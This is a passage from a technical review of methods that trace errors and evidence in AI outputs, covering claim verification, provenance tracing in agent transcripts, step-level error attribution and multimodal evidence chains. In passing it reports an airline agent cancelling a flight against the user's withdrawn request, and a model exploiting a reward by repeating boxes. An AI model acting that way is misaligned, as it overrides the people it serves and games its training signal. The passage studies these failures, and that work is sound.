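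The labels for the news claims are somewhat uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between annotators and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where no annotator reported being unsure.

The table compares VeriTrail with a search that retrieves the 15 most similar passages, a small model trained to check claims, and two models that read the source text directly. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so the rarer unsupported claims count equally. Each cell gives the result for novels, then for news:

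| Method | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims found | Flagged claims that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0% / 76.6% | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5% / 79.5% | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Search | 69.6% / 75.1% | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 62.2% / 72.1% | 60.4% / 43.3% | 29.9% / 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1% / 49.8% | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% |
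| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60.7% / 62.9% | 17.7% / 29.1% | 68.0% / 60.7% |

VeriTrail has the best macro F1 on both datasets, but its errors depend heavily on q. With q = 1, more than half of the flagged claims about novels were supported, so it could name a stage for an error that didn't exist. With q = 3, false alarms were much rarer, but it missed 29% of the unsupported claims about novels and 44% of those about news. The graphs for novels have only four stages, so three rounds are enough to reach the novel's text, which may be why the extra rounds helped most there.

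VeriTrail's advantage over ordinary search is fairly small on news, and with q = 3 it found slightly fewer unsupported claims. The two models that read the source text directly are also old, and newer ones would probably do better. VeriTrail's main benefit is therefore the trail it leaves through the intermediate texts.

Producing that trail can be expensive. With GPT-4o and q = 3, VeriTrail cost $2.12 per news claim, close to the $2.41 for human annotation. Search with the same model cost $0.04. An answer in DiverseSumm+ contains 28 claims on average, so checking a whole answer would cost about $59. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and q = 1, the cost falls to $0.14 per claim, or about $4 per answer. VeriTrail still beat the other methods with this setup in a test on about a third of the claims. With q = 3, it checked only about 1% of the nodes in the news graphs, and costs would be far higher if it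 had to read them all.

The scores also don't show how often VeriTrail identifies the stage where an error entered, because the human labels record only whether the sources support each final claim. To measure this, someone would have to find the faulty steps by hand or plant errors at known stages.

### When tracing stops at the latest restatement

VeriTrail needs a complete graph of the process, but an agent's conversation usually records only the order of the messages, not which earlier messages each one depends on. Tang and colleagues developed Tokengeist to build the graph from the conversation.

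In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. That claim depends on an earlier message in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance entry in a booking record, which it had found using the customer's ID.

Methods such as attention scores and ContextCite normally trace a statement in a single pass over everything before it. In this example, a single pass missed the customer's health reason and ID, and gave the highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance.

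Tang and colleagues call this problem provenance collapse. An intermediate message already contains the information from the original source, so the model has little need to attend to that source again. Tracing then stops at the latest restatement.

Tokengeist avoids this by repeating the trace from each message it finds:

1. A base method, such as attention or ContextCite, scores each earlier sentence for its influence on the words that someone wants to trace.
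2. Each message gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and Tokengeist keeps the top three messages.
3. If a message came from the user or the system's instructions, the trace ends there.
4. If it is the result of a tool call, Tokengeist follows a fixed link to the agent's message that made the call. The model didn't write the result, so there is no attention to measure for it.
5. If it is one of the agent's own messages, Tokengeist returns to the first step and traces that whole message, up to a depth of eight links.

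The resulting graph can have many weak links, so Tokengeist prunes it. It keeps a link from message v to an earlier message u only if

s(v, u) ≥ 0.85 · (highest score of any link from v)

If three links score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, the cut-off is 0.085, and only the first two remain. A relative cut-off is useful because the typical score varies across a conversation.

### How much repeated tracing recovers

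Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 pieces of text from 685 agent conversations, each with a reference graph of its sources. The conversations come from two existing datasets, ConFETTI and TauBench. The longest path to a source averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench.

Source recall is the share of original sources that a method finds. Edge F1 measures how well its links match those in the reference graph. These are averages over four open models, with attention as the base method:

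| Method | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 33.7% | 15.4% | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Single pass with fixed tool link | 52.0% | 16.2% | 56.7% | 30.4% |
| Tokengeist | 91.9% | 86.9% | 70.3% | 52.5% |

Across the individual models and datasets, source recall rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. The fixed link accounts for over half of the improvement in edge F1 on ConFETTI, where the chains are short. On TauBench, it accounts for almost none of the improvement in source recall, and most of the benefit comes from tracing the agent's own messages.

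Tokengeist is better at finding original sources than at recovering the path to them. On TauBench, its edge F1 was 52.5%, so many links were wrong or missing. Its results also depend on the base method. With AttnTrace, source recall for the weakest model on TauBench was only 38.3%.

A single pass could also fail because the source is far back in a long conversation, so Tang and colleagues compared sources at similar distances. Among sources within four messages of the target, a single pass over ConFETTI found 65.0% of those one link away but only 29.9% of those two or three links away. The number of links therefore matters even when the source is nearby.

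In TauBench, distance probably causes much of the problem too, though they argue that distance alone matters much less than the number of links. Among sources one link away, a single pass found 59.1% of those within four messages but only 18.6% of those at least ten messages away. That drop is about as large as the effect of adding one or two links.

GPT-4.1 produced TauBench's agent messages, while Tang and colleagues measured attention in smaller open models that read the transcripts afterward. These measurements can show where the information appeared, but they are weak evidence about what influenced GPT-4.1.

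To address this, they had two open models rewrite the agent's messages and then trace their own text. With Llama-3.1-8B, Tokengeist's edge F1 was 83.0% on ConFETTI and 58.7% on TauBench, compared with 52.5% and 32.1% for a single pass. Repeated tracing therefore also helps when a model traces text it wrote itself. The scores are probably higher than they would be for conversations in general, because a piece of text counted only if the model had reproduced every step on its path, which favors short chains.

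The gain also appears when the base method is ContextCite, which tests influence by hiding sentences instead of using attention. With ContextCite, Tokengeist's average edge F1 was 65.8% on ConFETTI and 48.6% on TauBench. But with one of the models, each trace took about 23 seconds on ConFETTI and 70 seconds on TauBench, compared with roughly one second for attention.

### Who made the reference graphs

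Language models produced the reference graphs, so Tokengeist's scores measure agreement with those models' judgments. GPT-5.4 chose the pieces of text to trace and drew the first set of graphs. Three of the researchers then reviewed 100 of these graphs and judged 95% correct or nearly correct. They gave the same rating in 64 cases and settled the others through discussion.

Automatic checks were less favorable, finding at least one formal defect in 18.9% of GPT-5.4's graphs, such as a quote that didn't appear in the cited message or a link to a later message. The researchers improved the instructions and had three more GPT models draw new graphs. For most pieces of text, they used a graph that passed the automatic checks and had the same set of messages as at least one other model's graph. One researcher, who didn't know which model had drawn which graph, decided 52 difficult cases.

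The released graphs have no formal defects, but some of their links may still be wrong. People directly reviewed graphs for at most 152 pieces of text, or about 4% of the benchmark. All four annotators were GPT models, so they may share mistakes that a vote would not remove.

### The source of an error and the evidence against it

Tokengeist finds the source of an error, such as the withdrawn request to cancel a flight, much more reliably than the evidence that would correct it. Tracing repeatedly instead of in a single pass greatly improved the results for sources but not for corrections. A single pass had an F1 of 0.16 for sources, about a quarter of Tokengeist's, and 0.30 for corrections, about the same as Tokengeist's. This makes sense because a correction that the agent ignored did little to produce the error.

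Tang and colleagues then did the reverse, replacing the wrong value in 19 statements with the right one. In one statement, the agent had written that an appointment ran from 1:35 AM to 2:00 PM, but the end time in the tool result was 2:00 AM. After correction, attention found the direct evidence with an F1 of 0.90. Tokengeist and a single pass did equally well at this, but Tokengeist was better at tracing the evidence to its original sources (0.48 against 0.13).

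Someone who already knows the correct value can therefore use a trace to find correcting evidence, but that value is often what the user is trying to find. It would probably work better to search separately for evidence on the same subject, as HART does, and use the trace to find out how the error arose.

Some hallucinations have no source in the conversation because the agent invented them. Tokengeist's default settings don't account for this. The pruning rule compares links only with one another, so it always keeps the strongest link, however weak, and a user could easily mistake that link for the cause of the hallucination. The benchmark contains only 108 pieces of text labeled as hallucinations, so all the results on errors are rough.

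The cancelled flight also shows why checking whether an agent's statements are supported isn't enough. The agent did cancel the flight, so a tool result would support its statement that it had. VeriTrail would probably not flag that statement, even though the agent had ignored the user's instructions.

### Naming the responsible step

A trace shows where information came from, but someone still has to decide which step was wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether language models can do this. They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

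responsible step = min { t : the answer is wrong, but correcting step t would make it right }

In one example, an agent's first step matches three regions to the wrong labels, and a later step passes the mistake to a Python tool. Correcting the tool call might also fix the answer, but the first step is responsible because the error began there.

The benchmark has 693 records of agents at work, with an average of 7.6 steps. In 443 of them, the agent reached a plausible but wrong answer. People assigned each error to one of five categories:

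- Planning errors include false assumptions and unsuitable subgoals.
- Retrieval errors include bad search queries, false search results and inaccurate summaries of what the agent found.
- Reasoning errors are wrong inferences or calculations.
- Human-interaction errors come from incorrect messages by the user.
- Tool-use errors include missing or unnecessary tool calls and calls with the wrong inputs.

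Applying the definition would require running the agent again with a corrected step. The annotators instead read the records and judged which step was responsible, with the help of solutions and suggestions from language models. They agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases before discussion, so some of the labels are debatable.

The models received the question and the full record, but not the correct answer. The table shows how often they named the right step:

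| Model | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.4% | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.7% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20.9% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 43.8% | 15.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.9% | 28.1% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 35.0% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 26.9% | 30.5% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.3% | 26.8% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 4.9% | 32.7% |
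| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 19.5% | 28.8% | 41.1% | 8.7% | 21.2% |
| Random guessing | 9.6% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely better than guessing, and Qwen3-32B was the best of them. Tool-use errors were the hardest for the commercial models, and GPT-5 did worse than chance on them. This is likely partly because a model has to detect that the answer is wrong before it can trace the error to a step. A missing tool call is also hard to find in a record because it leaves no faulty text.

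These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary records, because Liu and colleagues removed many easy cases by excluding records on which GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B all gave the same judgment. Those four models also appear in the results, so the filter may have lowered their scores more than the others'. All the tested models now have successors.

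Showing the model the record one step at a time, and stopping at the first step it marked as wrong, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 21.2% to 31.2%. This more than tripled GPT-5's token use, but it may still be worthwhile when someone needs to repair a particular failure.

Averaged over three models, accuracy fell from 29.9% for records with up to five steps to 11.4% for those with at least 11. Part of this drop is inevitable because longer records have more steps to choose from.

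### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail | Every intermediate text, with a record of its inputs | A verdict, evidence sentences and usually an error stage |
| Tokengeist | A transcript that includes tool calls, plus a model to score it | A graph of the earlier messages that a statement depends on |
| Prompts in AgentHallu | The question, a record of the steps and a capable model | The responsible step and an explanation |

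None of the three needs access to the internals of the model that made the error. When Tokengeist uses attention as its base method, it needs the internals of the model that reads the transcript, but that can be a different, open model. Tokengeist can also score messages by how similar their wording is, which needs no internals. That version still raised source recall on ConFETTI from 58.5% to 80.7%, but its edge F1 reached only 37.4%.

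VeriTrail's requirement is the hardest to meet after the fact, because developers have to save every intermediate text while the system runs. The original collection of book summaries was missing some of these texts, so Metropolitansky and Larson had to regenerate the higher-level summaries before they could trace any claims.

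## Evidence chains that mix images and text

The photo caption about an architect born in Oslo adds a difficulty that purely written claims don't have. The chain that settles it is

photo → Sydney Opera House → Jørn Utzon → Copenhagen

The first link, recognizing the building, depends on the pixels, and the text searches can't start without it.

A mistake at this first link is hard to notice afterwards. The Auditorio de Tenerife, a concert hall in the Canary Islands, is also a white building with a curved roof by the water. A system that confused the two would find a page naming Santiago Calatrava as the architect and another giving his birthplace as Valencia. It would still correctly call the caption false, as in the mix-up with Peter Hall. But if the caption had said Copenhagen, which is true, the system would have called that false too and cited the same two accurate pages. A reader could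 check both pages without finding the error. To find it, they would have to compare the photo with a picture of the building the system named, so the chain should cite such a picture.

*HyperProve* (2026) documents the same kind of failure in a text-only system. For one four-hop question, the correct chain goes from California to Samuel Brannan, then to Sacramento and Rio Linda. The system got California right but then accepted Francis J. Banfield instead of Brannan, without supporting evidence. Its later searches led to New York City and New Jersey, with evidence that fitted Banfield but not the question. The paper suggests keeping several candidates open or rejecting unsupported ones, but tests neither idea.

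Chains that start from a picture seem difficult in general. *M3-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,125 questions about pictures, most of them with several hops. One question shows a stadium in the Portuguese city of Aveiro and asks which country its sport comes from. Without outside evidence, the best of 16 models answered only 32.6% of all the questions correctly. It scored 47.9% on single-hop questions and 29.2% on those with at least four hops. Newer models would probably do better. Some questions may allow shortcuts, since a model that recognizes a football pitch can answer the Aveiro question without identifying the stadium. *Piecing It All Together* (Wang, Rangapur and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested models on 15,000 claims paired with text, images and tables, and found that they struggled more as the number of hops increased.

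In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), 62% of the errors on multi-hop questions about images involved a second search that depended on the first answer. The paper gives the example of a question about who directed the film featuring the landmark in a picture. The 62% is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it doesn't show that such questions are harder than others. More rounds of retrieval improved accuracy on 840 multi-hop questions, from 44.3% with one round to 52.7% with two and 55.1% with three.

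### Page screenshots in, a chain of boxes out

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Evidence*, developed a method that marks every link of a chain on an image. They presented it at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. The images are screenshots of web pages or slides:

1. The model receives a question and five labeled screenshots in random order.
2. For each hop, it writes a short sub-question, the label of the page that answers it, and the coordinates of one or more boxes around the evidence.
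3. It lists the hops in logical order and gives the final answer.

For example, to find out which university the director of *Inception* attended, the model should first draw a box around Christopher Nolan's name on the film's page, and then around the university's name on his page.

The model writes the whole chain in a single pass, with the probability

P(chain | q, D) = Π_t P(page t, boxes t, sub-question t | q, D, earlier hops)

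where q is the question and D is the set of five screenshots. Each hop can depend on the earlier ones, but the model never runs a new search between them.

To train and test it, the team built Wiki-CoE, a dataset of 70,418 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. They took screenshots of Wikipedia pages, matched the annotated evidence sentences to text on each page, and used the position of the matching text as the correct box. Wiki-CoE therefore tests whether a model can find text in a picture of a page, but not whether it can recognize a building. The second dataset, SlideVQA, has questions about slides, including charts and diagrams.

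### Training in two phases

The main model is a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. It learns to locate the evidence for one hop on one page in the first phase, then to write complete chains from five pages in the second. Both phases train it to reproduce the correct response token by token. The team also shifted, cropped and resized the pages and changed their order, so that the model couldn't rely on evidence always being in the same place.

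The first phase mainly improves the boxes. On Wiki-CoE, removing it lowered the share of evidence located from 80.4% to 73.1%, but lowered the share of correct answers only from 82.3% to 81.1%. Mixing the two kinds of training from the start resulted in 75.9% of the evidence being located, so the order matters too.

*Look As You Think* (2025) uses rewards to train a similar skill. The method compares each reasoning step with the part of the page inside that step's box and rewards a close match. A model could exploit this reward by repeating the same box, so the method also penalizes boxes that mark the wrong content.

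### Three measures of a chain

Liu and colleagues score each response in three ways:

- Answer accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.
- Chain accuracy requires the right page at each hop, in the same order as the reference.
- Localization accuracy requires the right page and a box that either has an IoU of at least 0.3 with the correct region or has its center inside it.

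The last rule is lenient because a box around a whole page would pass if the evidence were in the middle. None of the measures covers the sub-questions, so a response could get full marks even if it misstated how one page leads to the next.

These are the results for two general models, which received only instructions, and two that the team trained:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Chain of Evidence, 4B | Chain of Evidence, 8B |
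|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-CoE, answers | 81.2% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| Wiki-CoE, chain | 68.1% | 66.9% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Wiki-CoE, location | 31.7% | 7.4% | 71.1% | 80.4% |
| SlideVQA, answers | 58.5% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| SlideVQA, chain | 55.4% | 51.2% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| SlideVQA, location | 34.1% | 6.8% | 51.6% | 61.0% |

GPT-5 answered almost as many questions correctly as the trained 8B model, but located the evidence far less often. It may have answered some from memory, since all the questions are about Wikipedia topics. A test without the pages would show how many, but the paper doesn't include one.

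The comparison also favors the trained models because their training included 35,210 Wiki-CoE questions in the required format. Liu and colleagues found separately that open models cite evidence much better when they can quote it rather than give its coordinates, so the output format may explain much of Qwen3-VL-235B's 7.4%. It can't explain everything, because GPT-5 was also 26 points behind on chain accuracy, and choosing a page doesn't require coordinates.

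### Longer chains and unstated conclusions

The 8B model's chain accuracy fell from 96.4% on two-hop questions to 88.2% on four-hop questions, while its localization accuracy barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.5%. The team interprets the drop as errors carrying over from one hop to the next.

The type of question may matter more than its length. The four-hop questions seem to be the ones the paper calls bridge comparisons, since both make up 24.5% of the dataset. An example is whether the directors of two films have the same nationality. Chain accuracy was even lower on two-hop comparisons, at 85.2%, but reached 99.4% on two-hop questions that follow one fact to another. A comparison can usually start with either side, but the measure accepts only the reference order, so some chains counted as failures may be valid.

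The steady localization figure is probably an average over hops, because a measure that required every box in a chain to be right should fall as chains get longer. If each hop had an independent 80.5% chance of being right, all four boxes in a four-hop chain would be right only about 42% of the time (0.805⁴). The paper describes a stricter measure that requires the correct page and box at every hop, but its results tables don't include it.

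The 8B model did worst on inference questions, which rely on logical rules, such as that a parent's parent is a grandparent. It chose the right pages 99.5% of the time, but located the evidence only 38.4% of the time and answered 30.5% of the questions correctly. The team suggests that a model can't draw a box around reasoning that doesn't appear on the page. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reference boxes surround written facts, such as the name of someone's mother. Inference questions make up only 2.3% of the dataset, or roughly 800 training examples, so the model may have had too little training on them.

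### What text extraction loses

One SlideVQA question asks which safety measures were already in place when a figure rose by 41%. A bar chart links the 41% to 2010, and arrows on a timeline show when each measure began. Software that extracts the text would return "41%" and "2010", but not that they belong to the same bar.

On slides that are mostly text, the best system using extracted text answered 55.0% of questions correctly, compared with 61.0% for the 8B model using screenshots. On slides with many diagrams, the figures were 28.0% and 56.5%. The gap grew from 6 points to 28.5, which is good evidence that losing the layout matters.

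The overall comparison is weaker evidence. Using extracted text instead of screenshots lowered accuracy by 26.0 points on Wiki-CoE, more than the 22.3 points on SlideVQA. Most of the evidence in Wiki-CoE is ordinary sentences, which extraction should preserve well, so the text version probably had other weaknesses.

Screenshots can lose information too, if the text becomes too small to read. Reducing the images to 512 by 512 pixels lowered localization accuracy on Wiki-CoE from 80.4% to 64.4%.

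### The right pages were always among the candidates

These results don't test retrieval, which is their main limitation. Each set of five candidates contained all the correct pages plus distractors, so the model never had to work with a page missing. A four-hop question normally needs four pages, which leaves room for only one distractor. On Wiki-CoE, the distractors came from the whole collection of screenshots, so many were probably easy to rule out. SlideVQA's distractors were harder to rule out because they came from the same set of slides as the correct pages.

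A real search would often miss a page. The best retriever in DocHop-QA found all the necessary evidence for 48% of questions. If a search did equally well here, a model with a chain accuracy of 94.4% would produce a complete chain about 45% of the time.

### Counting hops through pictures

*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval with 1,863 questions that a system must answer from a collection of 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 images. The questions contain only text, but some describe what a thing looks like instead of naming it. An example in the question-writing instructions asks which country contains the cathedral with two square towers and a rose window. Several cathedrals fit that description, so questions like this need careful checking, which the team did with fixed rules and a language model.

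Each question comes from a graph in which both entities and images are nodes. Links connect entities through facts, such as who designed a building, and connect images to the entities they show. The number of hops is

h(q) = max_v d(v, a)

where a is the answer's node, v is any node in the part of the graph behind the question, and d is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In the opera house example, the photo is one link from the building, two from Utzon and three from Copenhagen, so the question has three hops. Moving from a picture to a name counts the same as moving from one fact to another. The average in CrossModalQA is 3.50 hops.

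This number doesn't measure how much evidence a question needs. To find out which *Brassica* species have yellow flowers, someone has to look at a picture of each species, even though none of the pictures is far from the answer. Questions about sets of images were the hardest type, which is probably why GPT-4o did worse on three-hop questions than on four-hop ones even when it had all the evidence.

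A retrieval system can find one relevant item and still miss most of the evidence a question requires. M²RAG found at least one relevant item in its first five results for 71.0% of questions, but on average it found only 32.2% of the items needed. With GPT-4o writing the answers, it got 14.2% exactly right. Two versions of another system got 19.0% and 19.2%, while GPT-4o without search got 24.3%.

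Cai and colleagues conclude that incomplete evidence distracts the model. This fits the results, but exact scoring exaggerates the effect for M²RAG because it marks an otherwise correct answer wrong for one unsupported addition. On F1, which gives partial credit, M²RAG scored 27.5 and GPT-4o alone scored 27.6.

The team also gave GPT-4o the correct evidence directly. These are its shares of exactly correct answers:

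| Path of the question | No evidence | Articles | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 20.2% | 75.7% | 30.9% | 77.3% |
| Text to image | 29.8% | 31.1% | 66.6% | 64.2% |
| Image to text to image | 37.2% | 39.4% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Several images to a shared answer | 21.7% | 81.1% | 43.5% | 82.9% |
| Set of images | 8.3% | 17.0% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| All questions | 24.3% | 49.8% | 50.2% | 66.1% |

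For questions that go from an image to text, the images added only 1.6 points once GPT-4o had the right articles. Those articles already name the thing the question describes, so supplying them completes the first hop for the model. Supplying the final image also reveals the entity that a text-to-image question is meant to make the model find. The scores with correct evidence therefore show how well GPT-4o can use evidence, but they are weak evidence of whether it could have identified a building itself.

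### Building a question backward from an image

In the opera house example, the image comes first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WeAgent-MMSearch*, built questions that end with an image, by working backward from it:

1. A model finds a target image online and a short fact that someone can learn only by looking at it.
2. It writes a question whose answer is the entity needed to find that image.
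3. It then writes a question that leads to the previous one, and repeats this until the chain has two to four searches.
4. It rejects the chain if the image is missing, if an intermediate question has more than one answer, or if the final answer appears in the question, the web address or the image's metadata.
5. It combines the remaining questions into one.

Suppose the target is a news photo of the Sydney Opera House lit up for a festival, and the answer is the color of the light. The previous question could be which opera house Jørn Utzon designed, and the one before that could be who won the 2003 Pritzker Prize for architecture. The combined question would include neither Utzon's name nor the building's.

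The team used this method to make training data and a test called VisTarget-Bench. People checked and corrected its 150 questions, 80 of which also start with an image. Without search tools, Qwen3-VL answered none correctly and Kimi K2.6 answered about 2%, so memory alone is of little use for answering them. Kimi K2.6 also helped build the questions and judged the answers, so the scoring could favor answers like its own.

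With search tools, the team's trained model answered 30.2% correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 42.0% and Claude Opus 5 40.7%, each in a single run. With only 150 questions, the standard error of each score is about 4 points, so the order of these three models is uncertain.

Many search tools return only text to the model, even when they find an image. When the team stopped passing retrieved images back to their trained model, its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 10.4%. The model had been trained with such images, which may explain part of the drop. Kimi K2.6, which had no such training, scored 33.8% with the team's tools and 20.0% with another set, although the two sets differ in other ways too.

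VisTarget-Bench also asks models to cite the image behind their answer. The trained model cited an image in only 20.7% of its responses. Of those, 87.1% cited the target image, and 77.8% of the responses that cited the target image had the right answer. Together, these rates mean that the model both answered correctly and cited the target image on about 14% of all questions, which is fewer than half of the questions it answered correctly. It may have used the target image in other cases without citing it, but a user could not check this.

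### Combining images and text before the search

A system can also combine an image with its text before it searches, so that each helps to interpret the other. One example in *MEVER* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the claim that the language model RoBERTa is less accurate than another model, XLNet, when both have ten layers. A chart shows RoBERTa's line above XLNet's at ten layers, so the claim is false.

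MEVER builds a graph with two layers, one for texts and one for images. Links connect each text to its own images, and connect the images of the same text to one another. At each of 12 processing steps, MEVER passes information in both directions:

1. It computes a weighted average of the vectors for a text's images, Σ_i a_i·z_i, where z_i is the vector for image i and the weights a_i depend on both the text and the image. The text encoder can attend to this average as if it were an extra word.
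2. The image encoder receives the text's vector and a summary of the related images in the same way.

MEVER gives each text a single vector that also contains information from its images, and compares this vector with the claim's vector, so it never ranks an image alone against a text alone. This should reduce the problem of the modality gap, but only for images that have a related text.

Images helped on all four datasets tested, raising the share of evidence found in the first three results by 1.4 to 4.3 points and the F1 score for verdicts by 2.2 to 7.4 points. One of the datasets was MOCHEG, on which four general models had done worse with images in *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*. MEVER was trained to combine images and text, which may explain the difference.

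However, MEVER's verdicts are weak evidence that it traced the claims. On MR2, a dataset of online rumors, its first three results included only 13.1% of the annotated evidence. Three results could not include all the evidence for the average claim, which has more than six evidence texts. But MEVER's verdicts had an F1 of 77.7 with this partial evidence, slightly higher than the 76.0 with the annotated evidence, so they may depend partly on the wording of the claims.

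Like HART, MEVER can't follow a chain of evidence, because it scores each piece separately against the claim and connects the pieces only after the search.

### Plausible links that the image contradicts

A chain that confuses the Sydney Opera House with the Auditorio de Tenerife sounds reasonable, and only the photo shows that it is wrong. Driscoll, Christoforos and Davis (2026), in *LogicGaze*, designed a test for errors of this kind, using chains of events instead of facts about buildings. Each chain has an initial event, a reaction and a consequence. The team also wrote false reactions and consequences that are meant to sound likely but contradict the picture. The material comes from about 5,000 photos and 40,000 video clips, and the test has three tasks:

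- The model chooses the one chain that matches the picture from several options.
- The model writes its own chain based on the picture.
- The model receives only false chains and has to reject them all.

The last task is the most useful for tracing, because a system that always picks the best available option would fail it. A similar test for the opera house photo would offer several wrong buildings, each followed by accurate facts about its architect, and choosing any of them would count as an error.

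Some of the published examples are poor, however. One initial event is a chair groaning, which nobody can confirm from a photo. One false event is a dog levitating, which a model could reject without looking at the image. A model wrote the chains, and people checked a random 10% of them.

The paper's abstract also claims that the test exposes serious weaknesses in current models, but the results tables cover only text-based question answering. The tables give no scores for the three visual tasks, so it isn't yet known how often models accept a plausible link that the picture contradicts.

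## Following influence through a model's reasoning

*Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model can answer a question about an image correctly even if its written reasoning doesn't match the image or reflect how it reached the answer. Finding out how the model reached its answer requires tracing influence through the words that many models write before they answer.

These words make the image's influence hard to measure. Suppose a model receives the photo of the Sydney Opera House and writes, "The white shells belong to the Sydney Opera House. Jørn Utzon designed it. He was born in Copenhagen." The shells in the photo led to the word "Sydney", which led to "Utzon", which led to "Copenhagen". A method that measures only direct influence may stop at the model's own text and miss the photo. Tracing stopped at the latest restatement in a similar way in the conversations Tang and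 colleagues studied.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attribution method on a text retrieval task. The method gave the model's own reasoning about 80% of the credit for the answer, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. It ranked 26% of the relevant input tokens in its top tenth when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when the model reasoned first.

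### Adding up every path

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, developed a method called VTrace for models that reason about images. In one example, a photo of an officer in a cap, the cap influences the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranks 164th of the 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest single path, and 2nd when VTrace adds up all the paths. These ranks come from the method's own scores, so they show how much it matters how influence is counted, but not that the cap is really the second most influential patch.

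VTrace works on a finished response, which it keeps fixed:

1. It scores the direct influence of every token on every later token.
2. It adds up all the paths from each token to the answer.
3. It rescales the image scores so that people can compare them with the text scores.

For the first step, VTrace uses the updates that attention makes to each token's vector. In every layer, attention adds a weighted mix of vectors from earlier tokens. VTrace measures how far one earlier token's contribution points in the same direction as the whole update:

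f̃_i = f_i − average of f over all input tokens in the same modality as i

W_ij = average over layers of max(0, Σ_heads a_ji · ⟨f̃_i, Δ_j⟩) / ‖Δ_j‖

where f_i is the vector that token i contributes, a_ji is the attention that token j pays to it, and Δ_j is the update to token j.

Subtracting the average contribution removes what all patches share, much as it narrows the modality gap in a search. Suppose two patches contribute the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) to an update in the direction (1, 1). Their dot products with that direction are 11 and 9, so the patches look almost equally important. After VTrace subtracts their average, (10, 0), the dot products are 1 and −1, and only the first patch gets credit.

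For the second step, VTrace divides all the weights by the largest one to get a matrix Ŵ, then computes

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

The kth power of Ŵ covers the paths with k links, and γ can discount longer paths. Influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no path can loop and the sum has a finite number of terms. A single matrix inversion therefore gives the exact total.

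Suppose patch A has a direct weight of 0.05 to the answer. It also influences two words in the reasoning with a weight of 0.5 each, and each word influences the answer with a weight of 0.6. Without normalization or a discount, its total is

0.05 + 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.65

Patch B has a direct weight of 0.40 and no indirect paths. The ranking depends on what the method counts:

| Counting rule | Patch A | Patch B |
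|---|---|---|
| Direct influence only | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Strongest path only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All paths | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Normalization can also change the ranking. If the largest weight anywhere in the response were 2, VTrace would halve every weight. Patch A's direct weight would fall to 0.025 and each indirect path to 0.075, for a total of 0.175, while patch B would score 0.20 and move ahead. One unusually large weight can therefore shift the ranking toward short paths, even if it is unrelated to either patch.

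Setting γ to 0.5 would have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues use γ = 1, which worked best for VTrace on their benchmarks. When they added the path sum to an older method called IFR, a γ of about 0.5 worked best.

The score for a token also includes influence that reaches it from earlier tokens and passes through it:

score(r) = (1 + influence reaching r) × influence from r on the answer

An image patch can receive influence from the patches before it, so this formula may slightly favor patches that come late in the model's reading order.

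### Dividing credit between image and text

Text tokens often get much higher scores than image patches, so important patches can rank below punctuation and answer options. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a photo, but neither of two earlier methods ranked any image patch among its top ten tokens.

VTrace corrects for this by hiding the whole image, all of the question's text, and then both. It measures how much the log-probability of the response falls each time. Suppose hiding the image costs 2 units, hiding the text costs 5 and hiding both costs 6. The two separate costs add up to 7, so they overlap by 1. Shapley values divide the joint cost by averaging over the order in which the two could disappear:

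image = ½ · (2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5

text = ½ · (5 + 6 − 2) = 4.5

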